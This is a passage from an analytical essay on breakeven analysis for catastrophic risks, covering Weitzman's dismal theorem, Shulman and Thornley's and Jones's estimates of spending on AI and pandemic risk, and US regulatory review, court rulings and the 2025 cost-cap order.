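Sunstein's own statement of the result is inconsistent. The draft says that a $5 billion rule is justified at the $150 billion loss if it cuts the risk by one percent, but then gives the reduction as "one in thirty". One in thirty, or 3.3 percentage points, is the correct threshold, since one percent of $150 billion is only $1.5 billion. A later essay, *Financial Regulation and Cost-Benefit Analysis* (Sunstein 2015), lowers the rule's cost to between $700 million and $2 billion and changes the fraction to 1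 in 75, which is correct for the top of that range. But it keeps the claim about one percent, which is still $500 million short of the $2 billion cost. The claim is further off if "one percent" means one percent of the existing risk. With one crisis every 50 years, such a rule would save $30 million a year at the $150 billion loss.

His essay also describes a rule that breakeven analysis can reject. The rule would cost $2 billion and aims to prevent an event that would cost between $5 billion and $20 billion. Even if the loss were $20 billion, the rule would need a 1 in 10 chance of averting it to break even. This conclusion depends on everyone accepting the $20 billion ceiling. Without an agreed ceiling, a supporter can always cite a larger loss, so the analysis can no longer reject the rule.

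Sunstein concedes that a 1 in 75 reduction from a single rule might seem high and speculative, and says that the agency would then have to consider other figures in the range. But an agency that cannot defend a reduction of 1.3 percentage points could switch to the $3 trillion loss and defend 0.07 points instead, without having learned anything about how the rule works. To prevent this, the agency should choose its loss estimate before it calculates the threshold, and explain the choice.

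One way to choose is to average the estimates, as in the gas release example. Suppose an official gives a weight of 50 percent to $150 billion, 45 percent to $3 trillion and 5 percent to $51 trillion. The average loss is about $4 trillion, and almost two-thirds of it comes from the estimate the official thinks least likely. Adding a 1 percent chance of a loss ten times the largest estimate raises the average to about $9 trillion. The average therefore depends heavily on the estimates with the least evidence behind them.

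### Weitzman's theorem and the replies

In his 2009 article *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, the Harvard economist Martin Weitzman studied what happens when this process has no natural stopping point. His analysis depends on the difference between thin and fat tails. In a thin-tailed distribution, such as the bell curve, extreme outcomes become unlikely so fast that they add almost nothing to the average. In a fat-tailed distribution, their probability falls more slowly. Suppose each tenfold increase in the loss makes it ten times less likely. A 10 percent chance of losing $100 billion, a 1 percent chance of losing $1 trillion and a 0.1 percent chance of losing $10 trillion then each add $10 billion to the expected loss, as does every further tenfold increase.

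Weitzman's result holds even though an economy cannot lose more than everything it has, because he measured losses in welfare instead of dollars. In the utility function that economists commonly use, an extra dollar is worth more to people as they get poorer, and its value rises without limit as their consumption approaches zero. In one standard version, someone left with a tenth of today's consumption values an extra dollar 100 times as much as today, and someone left with a hundredth values it 10,000 times as much. Even if the worse outcome is only a twentieth as likely, it counts five times as much in the calculation.

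An analyst who estimates the spread of outcomes from limited data has to allow for the true spread being wider than the estimate. Including that uncertainty gives the combined distribution a fat tail, even if the underlying one is a bell curve. Weitzman showed that, under these assumptions, there is no upper limit to what people today should give up to secure a little extra consumption in the future. He called this the dismal theorem. He then put a cap on the loss, related to the value of a statistical life, rather than concluding that society should spend everything it has. He argued that the answer could depend heavily on this cap, which nobody knows how to set.

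William Nordhaus, who built one of the main economic models of climate change, replied that the theorem holds only if the tail is fat enough, people are sufficiently averse to risk, and the value of a dollar rises without limit as consumption falls toward zero. The last condition implies that society would give up almost anything to avoid a tiny chance of extinction from any source, which is not how people or governments behave. Nordhaus also argued that society can learn about a danger like climate change and correct its course before the worst happens. This is a good reply for warming that takes decades, but a weaker one for an engineered pandemic or any AI disaster that develops faster than a government can respond.

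In *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (2011), the MIT economist Robert Pindyck objected that the utility function puts no limit on the value of a dollar. If the analyst sets any limit, the amount society should pay is finite even when the tail is fat. He also found that, depending on the limit and the other assumptions, a thin-tailed distribution can justify more spending than a fat-tailed one. This can happen because the thin-tailed distribution may put more probability on outcomes that are very bad but short of the worst.

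These replies make the expected loss finite, but its size still depends on the cap. Pindyck chose his cap, as Weitzman did, and a tenfold change in it could move a breakeven threshold by a similar factor. An agency therefore needs a reason for its cap that does not depend on how much it wants the rule.

### Counting people alive today

If an analyst counts only the deaths of a known population, each at the value of a statistical life, the loss is finite. Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* uses this approach against an argument common among longtermists, people who are particularly concerned with humanity's long-term future. The argument is that extinction would prevent an enormous number of future people from living good lives, so avoiding it matters more than almost anything else.

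They think this argument "overshoots" because it would commit a government to extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk, such as paying researchers to abandon technologies that are only slightly dangerous, or building underground colonies whose residents never leave. To pay for this, the government would have to raise taxes and cut programs like Social Security and medical care. Voters would not keep such a government in office, so the argument cannot guide policy in a democracy.

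Shulman and Thornley instead calculate how much Americans should pay to protect themselves. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They use the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next 100 years, which are 10 percent for an AI catastrophe, 5 percent for nuclear war and 3 percent for an engineered pandemic. Together these imply a 17 percent chance of a catastrophe in a century and about 1.85 percent in a decade. They then estimate the cost of a ten-year package of biodefense, monitoring of waterways and wastewater for new pathogens, measures against nuclear war, and AI safety and governance work. The total is about $320 billion, which they raise to $400 billion to be cautious.

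If the package lowers the chance of a catastrophe in the decade by 0.1 percentage points, it saves 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million per life, the lowest figure the Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion, or $646 billion after discounting for ten years at 7 percent. About 80 percent of the years of life saved would go to Americans alive today. Their share of the discounted value is $517 billion, so the package passes even if future generations are given no weight.

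To break even, the package has to lower the chance of a catastrophe in the decade by about 0.06 percentage points, or 0.08 if only living Americans count, which is 3 to 4 percent of the baseline chance. The paper defends the larger figure of 0.1 points by asking the reader to imagine a great many worlds that match what we know about ours and differ in what we do not know. It claims that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of these worlds. This explains what the probability means, but it is not evidence that the package would work.

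The margin also depends on how an analyst values survival. As a check, Shulman and Thornley value each year of healthy life at $100,000, less than the figure they get by updating an old US benchmark for medical spending. The benefit then falls to $412 billion, just above the cost. At the original benchmark of $50,000, the benefit would be about half the cost.

The package budgets up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance, about 3 percent of the total. On the same assumptions, this spending would need to lower the chance of a catastrophe by only 0.0015 percentage points over the decade to break even, while the biological measures, at about $300 billion, would need to lower it by nearly 0.05. A reader could accept the case for the AI spending and still doubt the rest.

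Future generations can still count to the extent that living people will pay to protect them. If Americans would contribute an average of $5 a year toward refuges where survivors of a catastrophe could rebuild, the government could justify spending $1.65 billion a year on them. People's willingness to pay limits this sum, whereas the longtermist estimate of the loss can grow without limit.

A finite cap on losses may still be too high to separate good rules from bad ones. On Shulman and Thornley's assumptions, one catastrophe would kill about 183 million Americans, a loss of $1.3 quadrillion, or more than 40 years of US output. A rule that cost $5 billion a year would break even if it lowered the yearly chance of catastrophe by four in a million. Almost any serious precaution might achieve a reduction that small, and nobody could detect whether it had.

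### Jones's calculation for AI

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts with a 1 percent chance of death from AI. At $10 million a life, avoiding that risk is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the annual output per person of about $85,000. If the danger lies 10 to 20 years ahead, avoiding it would be worth 5 to 10 percent of income a year, before accounting for how well the spending works. Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up nearly 4 percent of output in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. He adds that few people think that response was the best possible.

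His model allows for spending that works imperfectly. Some of the risk cannot be removed at any price, and each additional dollar removes less than the one before. If p is the chance of extinction without any spending, φ the share of it that spending can remove, ξ the share of the removable part that one year's GDP would eliminate, and G the number of years of GDP spent, the remaining risk is

p × [(1 − φ) + φ × (1 − ξ)^G]

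The table gives his central values and the ranges he used in 10 million simulations, in which every value in a range was equally likely.

| Assumption | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of extinction without spending (p) | 1 percent | 0 to 2 percent |
| Share that spending can remove (φ) | 50 percent | 0 to 100 percent |
| Share of the removable part that a year's GDP eliminates (ξ) | 50 percent | 0 to 99 percent |
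| Value of a life | $10 million | $5 million to $15 million |
| Years until the danger arrives | 10 | 5 to 20 |

With the central values, Jones concludes that society should spend 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years, which would lower the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. Optimal spending stays above 5 percent of GDP when he changes any one assumption, for example by supposing that spending can remove only a fifth of the risk. In the simulations, optimal spending is at least 1 percent of GDP a year in 65.1 percent of cases and zero in 33.1 percent, where the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it. If he also counts one future generation as large as the present one, the share of cases with optimal spending of at least 1 percent rises to 84.2 percent.

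These percentages describe the ranges he chose, not the probability that the spending would be worthwhile. ξ matters most here, and he has no data on it because nobody has ever spent a year's GDP on making AI safer.

The results in this March 2025 version also fail a simple breakeven check. Jones calculates that eliminating all of the removable risk is worth about 60 percent of one year's GDP. Spending 15.8 percent a year for ten years costs about 158 percent of one year's GDP. The program would therefore cost more than twice what it could save even if it eliminated all of the removable risk, and in his model it eliminates only two-thirds. The discrepancy seems to come from the units. His equation treats the ten-year period as a single unit of income but measures the value of a life in single years of consumption, so it understates the cost about tenfold.

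His more modest conclusion might survive this correction if the danger is greater than he assumed. Spending 1 percent of GDP a year for ten years costs about $8,500 a person. By his formula, that would lower the risk by about 0.034 percentage points, which is worth $3,400 at $10 million a life. The spending would break even if the chance of extinction without it were about 2.5 percent instead of 1 percent. He cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median answer was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. At 5 percent, the benefit would be about twice the cost.

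Smaller sums may be easier to justify than his formula suggests, because it assumes that the first few billion dollars are only slightly more effective than later ones. Shulman and Thornley estimate that the world spends less than $100 million a year on reducing the risk of an AI catastrophe, and they expect the best opportunities to be cheap. If they are right, spending a few billion dollars could pass a test that spending hundreds of billions fails.

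### Values measured on small risks

Critics can also question the use of $10 million a life for such large risks. The studies behind that figure typically concern yearly risks of around 1 in 10,000, and Jones applies it to a risk 100 times larger. Most people could not pay the implied $100,000 in a year, and each further dollar they gave up would mean a greater loss of comfort and security. The amount they would pay should therefore rise more slowly than the risk. Jones allows for part of this by treating each extra dollar given up as a greater loss than the last, but his value for a life still comes from studies of small risks.

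This objection has much less force against Shulman and Thornley. Their package costs about $120 a person a year and lowers each American's yearly risk of death by about 1 in 18,000, which is within the range the studies cover. The figure therefore suits their package, even though the event causing the deaths would be enormous.

For large risks, the figure could also be too low, because it measures what people would pay for safety, and their income limits that. If people have a right not to bear a risk that a company creates, the relevant figure is the amount they would accept to bear it, which their income does not limit. Sunstein's 2014 draft reports that the two figures do not seem to differ for small risks. They could differ greatly for a 1 percent chance of death, since many people might refuse any sum.

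### Probabilities too small to check

There are no records of an event that has never happened, but Shulman and Thornley reply that other evidence exists, including near misses such as the Cuban Missile Crisis, statistical models and trends in technology. They add that their conclusion requires only that the risks exceed some low value. This is a reasonable defense of estimates of the baseline risk, though Shulman and Thornley also warn that AI researchers' answers to one earlier survey changed implausibly with minor changes in wording. It gives less support to estimates of a policy's effect, because a high chance of disaster does not show that a particular measure would lower it.

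An official can take unlikely disasters seriously, as Farber urges, and still ask how the disaster would unfold, which step the rule would interrupt, and how often disasters would follow that path. For example, if 10 percent of the risk comes from disasters that involve the step a rule covers, and the rule stops a fifth of those disasters, it removes 2 percent of the total risk. Critics can dispute either estimate, but a bare claim that the reduction is above zero is hard to dispute.

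Smaller disasters sometimes provide better evidence. Shulman and Thornley note that the Covid-19 pandemic cost the United States about $16 trillion by one estimate, and that pandemics this bad have happened about once a century. Their biological measures cost about $30 billion a year, so the measures would break even by lowering the yearly chance of such a pandemic by about 0.19 percentage points, roughly a fifth of the baseline. Shulman and Thornley think this reduction is easily achievable, which may be optimistic, but the case no longer relies on the probability of an unprecedented event. Any protection against worse pandemics is an additional benefit.

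### Rules that raise the risk

The claim that a rule lowers the probability by "more than zero" may be wrong, because countervailing risks can offset or reverse the rule's effect. Sunstein gives the example of strict controls on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, which might force some asthma medicines off the market. A financial rule might move lending from banks to firms that regulators watch less closely. If it lowered the yearly chance of a crisis by 0.5 percentage points at banks but raised it by 0.4 points elsewhere, the net reduction would be 0.1 points, too little to justify a $5 billion cost if a crisis would cause a $3 trillion loss.

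If the assumed loss is large enough, a rule that slightly raises the risk of catastrophe can do more expected harm than the rule itself costs. With the $1.3 quadrillion loss, a $5 billion rule that raised the yearly chance of catastrophe by one in 100,000 would add $13 billion a year in expected harm. A supporter who cites a very large loss to get a tiny breakeven threshold therefore has to be very sure that the rule does not raise the risk even slightly.

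There are serious arguments that some AI precautions could raise the risk of catastrophe. Shulman and Thornley describe a race in which the developers who most underestimate the danger are the most likely to deploy a system. A rule that slowed only the more careful developers could leave the lead to the others. Jones cites work by Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell, who suggest that faster growth may be safer if it shortens the period in which humanity is advanced enough to destroy itself but not rich enough to spend what safety requires. Neither argument shows that doing nothing is safe. A regulator has to compare how much a rule could lower the risk with how much it could raise it, and the size of the loss does not help with that comparison because it multiplies both.

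### Forgone benefits

A rule that delays a technology also delays its benefits, which can be large for the same reason that the losses are. Shulman and Thornley acknowledge that very cautious regulation could deprive people of new consumer goods and cures for diseases. About 3 million Americans die each year. If AI would eventually prevent 1 percent of those deaths, a rule that delayed this benefit by six years would lead to about 180,000 more deaths, almost exactly the number that their package prevents in expectation. Their package mostly pays for research, monitoring and diplomacy, so this objection does not apply to it directly, but it would apply to a rule that slowed development.

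Jones assumes in his model that AI will arrive in any case, and asks only how much to spend on making it safer. In an earlier paper, he asked what chance of killing everyone would be worth accepting for a technology that raised economic growth to 10 percent a year. He found that relatively large risks can be worth taking if AI also reduces mortality. The two papers are consistent because the same high value of life justifies both spending on safety and taking risks to get cures.

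Supporters of caution can reply that a delay only postpones the benefits, while extinction ends them. This matters a great deal to anyone who counts future generations, but less in a calculation limited to people now alive, since some of them would die during the delay. An analyst who counts only present lives to keep the loss finite has to count the deaths that a delay would cause in the same way.

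### Many catastrophes and one budget

Even if a rule has a positive effect and delays nothing, other precautions need money too. Sunstein raises this objection to the maximin principle, under which an agency prevents the worst outcome however unlikely it is. Regulators could adopt countless measures against catastrophes, and adopting them all might severely disrupt the economy in return for many very small reductions in risk. Sunstein would let an agency use the principle only if it had to decide before it could learn more, and would ask it to keep looking for the missing information.

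The measures also reduce one another's value, as the guards, background checks and cameras did at the chemical plants. Shulman and Thornley give an example in which an engineered pathogen has a 10 percent chance of infecting more than 1,000 people in a decade and, if it does, a 10 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, such as extinction. The total risk is 1 percent. Safer laboratory research would halve the chance of an outbreak, and a monitoring network would halve the chance that an outbreak became a catastrophe. Either measure alone removes 0.5 percentage points of risk, but adding the other then removes only 0.25.

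Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck showed more generally in *Averting Catastrophes* (2015) that society should not necessarily avert every catastrophe, even if the benefit of averting each one exceeds its cost. Each program leaves people with less to spend, so paying for the next one reduces their welfare more, and fewer programs may be worth funding together than would pass a cost-benefit test separately. An agency can allow for this by comparing how much risk each measure removes per dollar across dangers, and funding the most effective ones before considering the rest.

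## What reviewers and courts do with unquantified benefits

After an agency publishes a breakeven threshold for a rule, White House reviewers may dispute the number, and judges may ask why the agency has no estimate of the benefit. Whether a measure gets this kind of review depends on who wrote it.

### Which measures need an analysis

Circular A-4 applies to federal agencies, but Congress and state legislatures do not have to follow it when they write laws. For a bill that has cleared committee, the Congressional Budget Office estimates the effect on federal spending and revenue. It also reports whether the bill would impose costs on private firms above a set level, now about $200 million a year, but it does not estimate what harm the bill would prevent. State legislators usually get a fiscal note, which estimates the effect on the state's budget. A legislature can therefore pass a frontier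 AI bill without anyone in government asking how much harm it would have to prevent to cover its cost.

States often require more of their agencies. The Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research center at George Mason University, describes states as leaders in requiring economic analysis from regulators. California requires an assessment of any regulation with an economic impact above $50 million in a year, and the state's Department of Finance reviews the assessment. The requirement doesn't cover bills, so if the legislature passed an AI law and left the details to an agency, the agency's regulations might need an assessment that the law never had.

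Congress also gives federal agencies different instructions, often directing a particular agency to consider the economic effects of its rules or forbidding it to (Bull and Ellig 2019). The EPA is not allowed to consider cost when it sets national limits on common air pollutants. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must consider whether its rules promote efficiency, competition and capital formation.

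These instructions matter in court because Executive Order 12866, the source of most federal analyses, is not enforceable there. To win a case, a company has to show that the agency broke a statute, which may be the agency's own or the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law that forbids "arbitrary" and "capricious" decisions.

### Benefits without numbers in court

Once an agency publishes an analysis, judges can examine it closely. Caroline Cecot and Kip Viscusi explain in *Judicial Review of Agency Benefit-Cost Analysis* that a court may look at the choice of model or discount rate, and at whether the agency explained its method well enough for the public to comment. A court may use the analysis against a rule even when the agency did not rely on it.

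The best-known example of strict review is *Business Roundtable v. SEC* (2011). The SEC had required companies to put shareholders' board candidates on the company ballot if those shareholders had held at least 3 percent of the votes for three years. The federal appeals court in Washington, which hears many challenges to agency rules, struck down the rule. It found that the SEC had "inconsistently and opportunistically framed the costs and benefits". The SEC had not estimated what companies would spend to oppose the candidates, although figures from earlier contests were available.

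The same court was more lenient two years later in *Investment Company Institute v. CFTC*. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission had required certain investment funds to register and report data, partly to help prevent another financial crisis. The funds complained that the agency had put no number on that benefit. The judges replied that "the law does not require agencies to measure the immeasurable." They added that when Congress wants a rigorous quantitative analysis, it says so clearly in the agency's statute.

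In 2014 the court went further in a case about minerals that finance armed groups in and around the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The SEC had required companies to investigate and disclose whether their products contained such minerals. It expected the rule to cost $3 billion to $4 billion at first and $207 million to $609 million a year afterward, but could not quantify the humanitarian benefit. The judges accepted the lack of a figure, though they struck down part of the disclosure requirement on free speech grounds. They thought that even an estimate of lives saved would be pointless, because weighing it against costs in dollars would be an "apples-to-bricks comparison".

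Agencies make that comparison whenever they use the value of a statistical life. Spread over ten years at a 7 percent discount rate, the rule's costs come to roughly $630 million to $1.2 billion a year, so it would break even if it prevented about 60 to 120 deaths a year. It is hard to know whether disclosure by American companies could prevent that many deaths, but the threshold would at least have given people who study the conflict a specific number to debate.

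Courts ruled against agencies in two 2023 cases. In *GPA Midstream Association v. DOT*, the court in Washington rejected a safety standard for pipelines that gather gas and oil from wells. The regulator had not discussed costs and benefits when it proposed the standard, and never made a reasoned finding, as its statute required, that the benefits would exceed the costs. In *Chamber of Commerce v. SEC*, an appeals court in New Orleans ruled against a requirement that companies disclose more about buying back their own shares. The SEC had said it could not quantify most of the effects, but had not properly answered commenters who suggested ways to do so.

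Judges in these cases mostly accepted a missing number if the agency showed why it could not produce one. They were much less tolerant when the data existed or someone had proposed a method. A breakeven threshold might help an agency by showing that the agency took the cost seriously and identified what it did not know, but no major decision appears to have depended on one. Sunstein later considered a $600 million rule that reduces the risk of a financial crisis by an unknown amount. He thought the agency should ideally include a breakeven analysis, but that a court should not require one because a crisis would be so large.

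### The mercury rule

In 2012 the EPA limited emissions of mercury and other toxic pollutants from power plants. The Clean Air Act let the EPA regulate these plants only if it found regulation "appropriate and necessary". The EPA decided that cost was irrelevant to that finding, though it estimated the cost in its regulatory impact analysis.

| Yearly effect of the mercury rule | EPA's estimate |
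|---|---|
| Cost to power plants | $9.6 billion |
| Quantified benefit of cutting mercury and other toxic pollutants | $4 million to $6 million |
| Quantified benefit including cuts in other pollutants, mainly fine particles | $37 billion to $90 billion |

The $4 million to $6 million covered only one effect, IQ loss among children exposed before birth through freshwater fish their families caught. The EPA believed toxic emissions did other damage but had no figures for it. The much larger benefit came from reducing pollutants that the mercury program does not target but the same equipment removes.

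In *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that the EPA had to consider cost before deciding to regulate. Justice Scalia wrote that it was not rational to impose billions of dollars in costs for a few dollars in health or environmental benefits, but that the law did not require a formal analysis that put a money value on every effect. He left open whether the EPA could count the benefits of reducing other pollutants. The rule stayed in force while the EPA reconsidered.

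A breakeven calculation shows how much depends on the question Scalia left open. If only toxic pollutants count, their unquantified harms have to be worth almost $9.6 billion a year for the rule to break even, equivalent to about 960 deaths at $10 million each. If the other pollutants count, the rule's benefits exceed its costs by at least $27 billion a year, even without unquantified benefits. The EPA's later decisions followed this division. In 2016 it reaffirmed its finding, noting that the cost was a small percentage of the industry's revenue. In 2020, under President Trump, it withdrew the finding because it thought the unquantified benefits could not make up the difference. In 2023, under President Biden, it restored the finding. These decisions differed mainly in how much weight officials gave to unquantified benefits.

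Lawyers disagree about how far *Michigan* reaches. It may suggest that any agency has to consider cost unless its statute forbids it. Amy Sinden, a law professor at Temple University, thinks that people have exaggerated the change. Her paper *A “Cost-Benefit State”?* argues that the Court only narrowed its earlier presumption against considering costs, and that there are many ways to consider cost short of a full cost-benefit analysis. Scalia's refusal to demand a formal analysis supports her. Still, after *Michigan* an agency would be unwise to adopt an expensive rule while claiming that the cost did not matter. A Mercatus Center paper on judicial review agrees, though it notes that courts have never required agencies to choose the option with the greatest net benefits.

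### Whether financial regulators can quantify

The SEC's defeats prompted a debate about whether financial regulators can do this kind of analysis at all. John Coates, a law professor at Harvard, argued that they usually lack the information. Jeffrey Gordon of Columbia objected more fundamentally that financial rules change the system they regulate. A chemical causes cancer at the same rate whatever the law says, but banks reorganize in response to a new rule, so figures from before the rule may no longer apply.

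In *Financial Regulation and Cost-Benefit Analysis*, Sunstein replied that other regulators face this problem too. When the government tightens fuel economy standards, people buy different cars and drive different distances, but agencies still estimate the effects. He compared financial regulators with environmental regulators in the 1970s, when cost-benefit analysis also seemed impossibly difficult to many people. Eric Posner and Glen Weyl thought finance should in some ways be easier, because its gains and losses are already in money and the data are better.

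The critics' alternative was the professional judgment that Circular A-4 recommends. Sunstein thought this could hide political commitments or bias, and said that professional judgment without disciplined analysis had helped to cause the 2008 crisis. He has a point, but someone using breakeven analysis still has to judge whether a rule would prevent one crisis in 75 or one in 7,500. Posner and Weyl's argument does not help with this either, because regulators can put a money value on the loss but cannot measure how much a rule changes the chance of a crisis.

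Sunstein was more doubtful about who should enforce the analysis. He thought judicial involvement might well make matters worse, because judges are generalists, they add delay, and their decisions may depend on which president appointed them. He was more favorable to White House review, but noted that OIRA had only about fifty staff and little expertise in finance. He also thought a president might not want the blame for the SEC's decisions.

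President Trump settled the question of White House review with a 2025 order that brought independent agencies under OIRA review. OMB justified the order on constitutional grounds, arguing that executive power belongs to the president alone and that other officials exist to help him use it. This argument is about who controls the agencies, and would apply even if their analyses were excellent. The order exempts the Federal Reserve's monetary functions (Dobkin, Vesperoni and colleagues, 2026, *2025 Regulatory Year in Review*).

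### A 2024 forecast for frontier AI rules

In mid-2024 a researcher who had interviewed several administrative lawyers asked whether cost-benefit review could stop US frontier AI regulation. The worry was that federal methods emphasize the costs of regulating, such as slower innovation, over the harms a rule might prevent. The researcher concluded that review probably would not stop such regulation, and came to doubt that the methods were skewed this way.

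Analysis seldom determines what happens to a rule. Agencies often write it after they have chosen a policy. Cecot and the economist Robert Hahn examined 167 economically significant rules from 2015 to 2018 and found that only 37 quantified at least some costs and some benefits. OIRA tries to improve weak analyses, but it cannot hold up a rule that the president wants. Agencies withdraw about 6 percent of rules during OIRA's review, and OIRA formally returns fewer than 1 percent.

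The researcher thought that OIRA could do more to weaken narrow technical rules that have good analyses, because its economists have something definite to work with. They have less to work with when a rule is broad and its objectives are vague, and frontier AI rules would probably be broad. A developer could also sue, and about 30 percent of regulations challenged in court fail. But most challenges concern procedure or legal authority, and judges generally accept a contested estimate if the agency gives a reason for it.

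The researcher acknowledged how uncertain the conclusions were. Many came from reading or speaking to two to four people, and some from only one. The researcher gave no probability that an agency would abandon its own rule because of the analysis, and said that a new administration, a strict cap on regulatory costs, or judges who ignore precedent could change the answer.

The first two have happened. The Supreme Court also ended *Chevron* deference, under which judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law, in June 2024, shortly before the forecast appeared. Dobkin and colleagues report that the government now wins about half of its disputes over the meaning of statutes, down from about 70 percent. This threatens a frontier AI rule more than a disputed cost estimate does, because few existing laws mention frontier AI and an agency would have to rely on a broad reading of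 an older one.

The forecast's central idea, that political will usually beats analysis, still seems right. But it is less reassuring to supporters of regulation than it was in 2024, because a president's priorities can stop a rule with a strong analysis as well as carry through one with a weak analysis.

### The cap on regulatory costs

Executive Order 14192 of January 2025 requires agencies to identify at least ten existing regulations for repeal whenever they propose or issue a new one. For the 2025 fiscal year, the total added cost of all new rules, net of repeals, had to be "significantly less than zero". From 2026, the director of OMB gives each agency a yearly cost allowance. An agency can issue a rule that exceeds its allowance only if the law requires the rule or the director approves it in writing. OMB's *Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14192* (2025) requires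 savings from repeals to fully offset the cost of new rules.

To compare costs that last for different periods, OMB converts them to present values at 7 percent, assuming that a permanent rule lasts forever. OMB's *Accounting Methods under EO 14192* gives the example of an agency that issues a permanent rule costing $200 million a year and saves $200 million by delaying another rule for one year. The two cancel out in the first year, but the permanent rule has a present cost of about $2.9 billion, so the agency would still have to offset nearly all of it.

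OMB's *Regulatory Reform under Executive Order 14192* reports 646 deregulatory actions and five regulatory ones for 2025, a ratio of 129 to one, with savings of $211.8 billion. The Treasury accounts for about 60 percent of the savings. The ratio is so high partly because of how OMB defines the two categories. A new rule counts as regulatory only if it imposes costs and is significant enough for OIRA review, whereas any final action that saves money, however small, counts as deregulatory. Only 218 of the 646 changed the Code of Federal Regulations, the permanent collection of federal rules. OMB defends the broad definition as a way to encourage agencies to remove small burdens as well as large ones, and cites similar conventions in Canada and Britain.

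In the order published in the Federal Register, the administration mainly argues that the accumulated burden of federal rules restrains growth and innovation and is hard for an ordinary business to understand. An agency that examines one rule at a time may miss this burden, while a budget forces it to set priorities. The White House's *The Economic Benefits of Current Deregulatory Efforts* cites a study predicting that a moratorium on regulation would lower interest rates and cut the federal deficit by $630 billion over ten years.

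A cap on costs also addresses a weakness in breakeven analysis. Citing a larger loss lowers the breakeven threshold, but it does not raise the cap.

The critics include economists who have long supported strict review. Fraas, Lutter and Viscusi (2026), in *Another Trump Turn from Reaganism*, argue that the requirement "effectively replaces" the test of whether benefits justify costs. That test formally survives, since Trump kept Executive Order 12866, but OMB's table for 2025 has no column for benefits. If an agency repealed a rule that cost firms $100 million and prevented $300 million of harm, the table would record a $100 million saving. Masur and Posner considered the same problem under Trump's first-term order, which required two repeals for each new rule. They describe how a president might cancel a greenhouse gas rule whose benefits exceed its costs.

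It is hard to tell how much regulation the cap has prevented. The Government Accountability Office looked at five agencies after the first-term version ended, and three said it had not forced them to postpone any rules. The Coast Guard, however, had given lower priority to 13 projects. The new version is much stricter, but an administration that wants fewer rules would have issued fewer even without it.

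### Unquantified benefits of repeal

In October 2025 Jeffrey Clark, then OIRA's acting administrator, sent agencies OMB memorandum M-25-36, *Streamlining the Review of Deregulatory Actions*. It sets a presumptive limit of 28 days for OIRA's review of deregulatory rules, or 14 days when an agency is repealing a rule it considers plainly unlawful, instead of the usual 90. Clark argued that slow procedures protect old rules from repeal just as they delay new ones. He also reads the Administrative Procedure Act as allowing agencies to skip public comment when they repeal unlawful rules. The memorandum does not have the force of law (National Law Review, *Trump Administration Issues New Guidance to Boost Deregulatory Initiatives*, 2025), but it is likely to influence agencies.

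In the memorandum, Clark told agencies not to avoid quantification where it is possible, and gave pesticide disposal as a case that needs numbers on both sides. Fraas and colleagues' claim that the memorandum drops requirements for regulatory analysis is therefore too strong for repeals that rest on evidence about a rule's effects. For rules about dignity, such as the use of the American flag on wine labels, Clark thought a description in words was enough. He also asked agencies to consider "private-conduct liberty benefits", the value of leaving people and firms free to act, and to describe them in words when they could not be quantified.

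The Competitive Enterprise Institute, which campaigns for deregulation, welcomed this, arguing in *Regulation Renovation* that gains in freedom and innovation are real and deserve credit in the analysis. John Lewis, a lawyer at the advocacy group Governing for Impact, objected that the memorandum omits the benefits of regulation. He adds in *The Trump Administration's Latest Strategy to Rush Deregulation* that if unquantified liberty counts, so do unquantified dignity, equity and fairness. Another essay on Notice & Comment, the *Yale Journal on Regulation*'s blog, warns of double counting, because the original analysis presumably already counted lost choices among the rule's costs.

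Breakeven analysis can test these claims too. Suppose the government wants to repeal the basic guard rule for chemical plants, which costs $20 million a year and, according to the trials, prevents $28 million of expected harm. For repeal to break even, the added freedom would have to be worth $8 million a year beyond the money the plants save, or $80,000 for each of the 100 plants. An agency that believed this could say so, and readers could judge whether a plant manager would pay $80,000 a year for the right not to hire guards, even if someone else covered their wages.

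### The EPA's missing health benefits

In January 2026 the EPA issued limits on nitrogen oxide from gas turbines without quantifying the health benefits or giving them a money value, as it had normally done for about 30 years. According to Fraas and colleagues, the agency cited uncertainty about how air pollution spreads, how much a given exposure harms people, and how to value early deaths. The EPA plans to review its methods and seek peer review before it uses them again.

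Uncertainty is a good reason to publish a range instead of a single number, but a weaker reason to publish nothing, especially since the EPA's own science advisers had previously supported its treatment of uncertainty. The final rule was less strict than the proposal, and the analysis shows savings to businesses but no figure for the harm that the stricter version would have prevented. *The Problem of Unquantified Benefits* (Sinden, 2019) quotes an official warning that a net benefit figure can mislead when important effects have no money value.

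The EPA could have published a threshold even if it distrusted its estimates. For example, if the looser limits saved operators $20 million a year, the change would be worthwhile only if it led to fewer than two additional deaths a year. Scientists could then have said whether two deaths was near the bottom of the plausible range or far above it. The decision also seems to conflict with Clark's instruction to quantify where possible, since the EPA had a method for estimating these health effects. Regulators have no such method for a terrorist attack or an AI disaster.

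### What a threshold is worth under a cap

When an agency has to offset a new rule's cost, the threshold for that rule alone no longer answers the right question. The agency is choosing a package of one new rule and several repeals. If the repeals save S a year and give up benefits worth F a year, the absolute threshold for the whole package is

(C − S + F) / L

Suppose the agency offsets the cost of the chemical plant guards by repealing ten rules that together cost firms $20 million a year and prevented $30 million of harm. The costs cancel out, so the package satisfies the cap. But the guards now have to make up for $30 million of lost protection, so their threshold rises from 1 percentage point to 1.5. In the trials, the guards cut the yearly chance of a release by 1.4 points, so the country would be slightly worse off with the package than with neither change. If the ten old rules did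 nothing useful, F would be zero and the package would be worth adopting however little the guards achieved.

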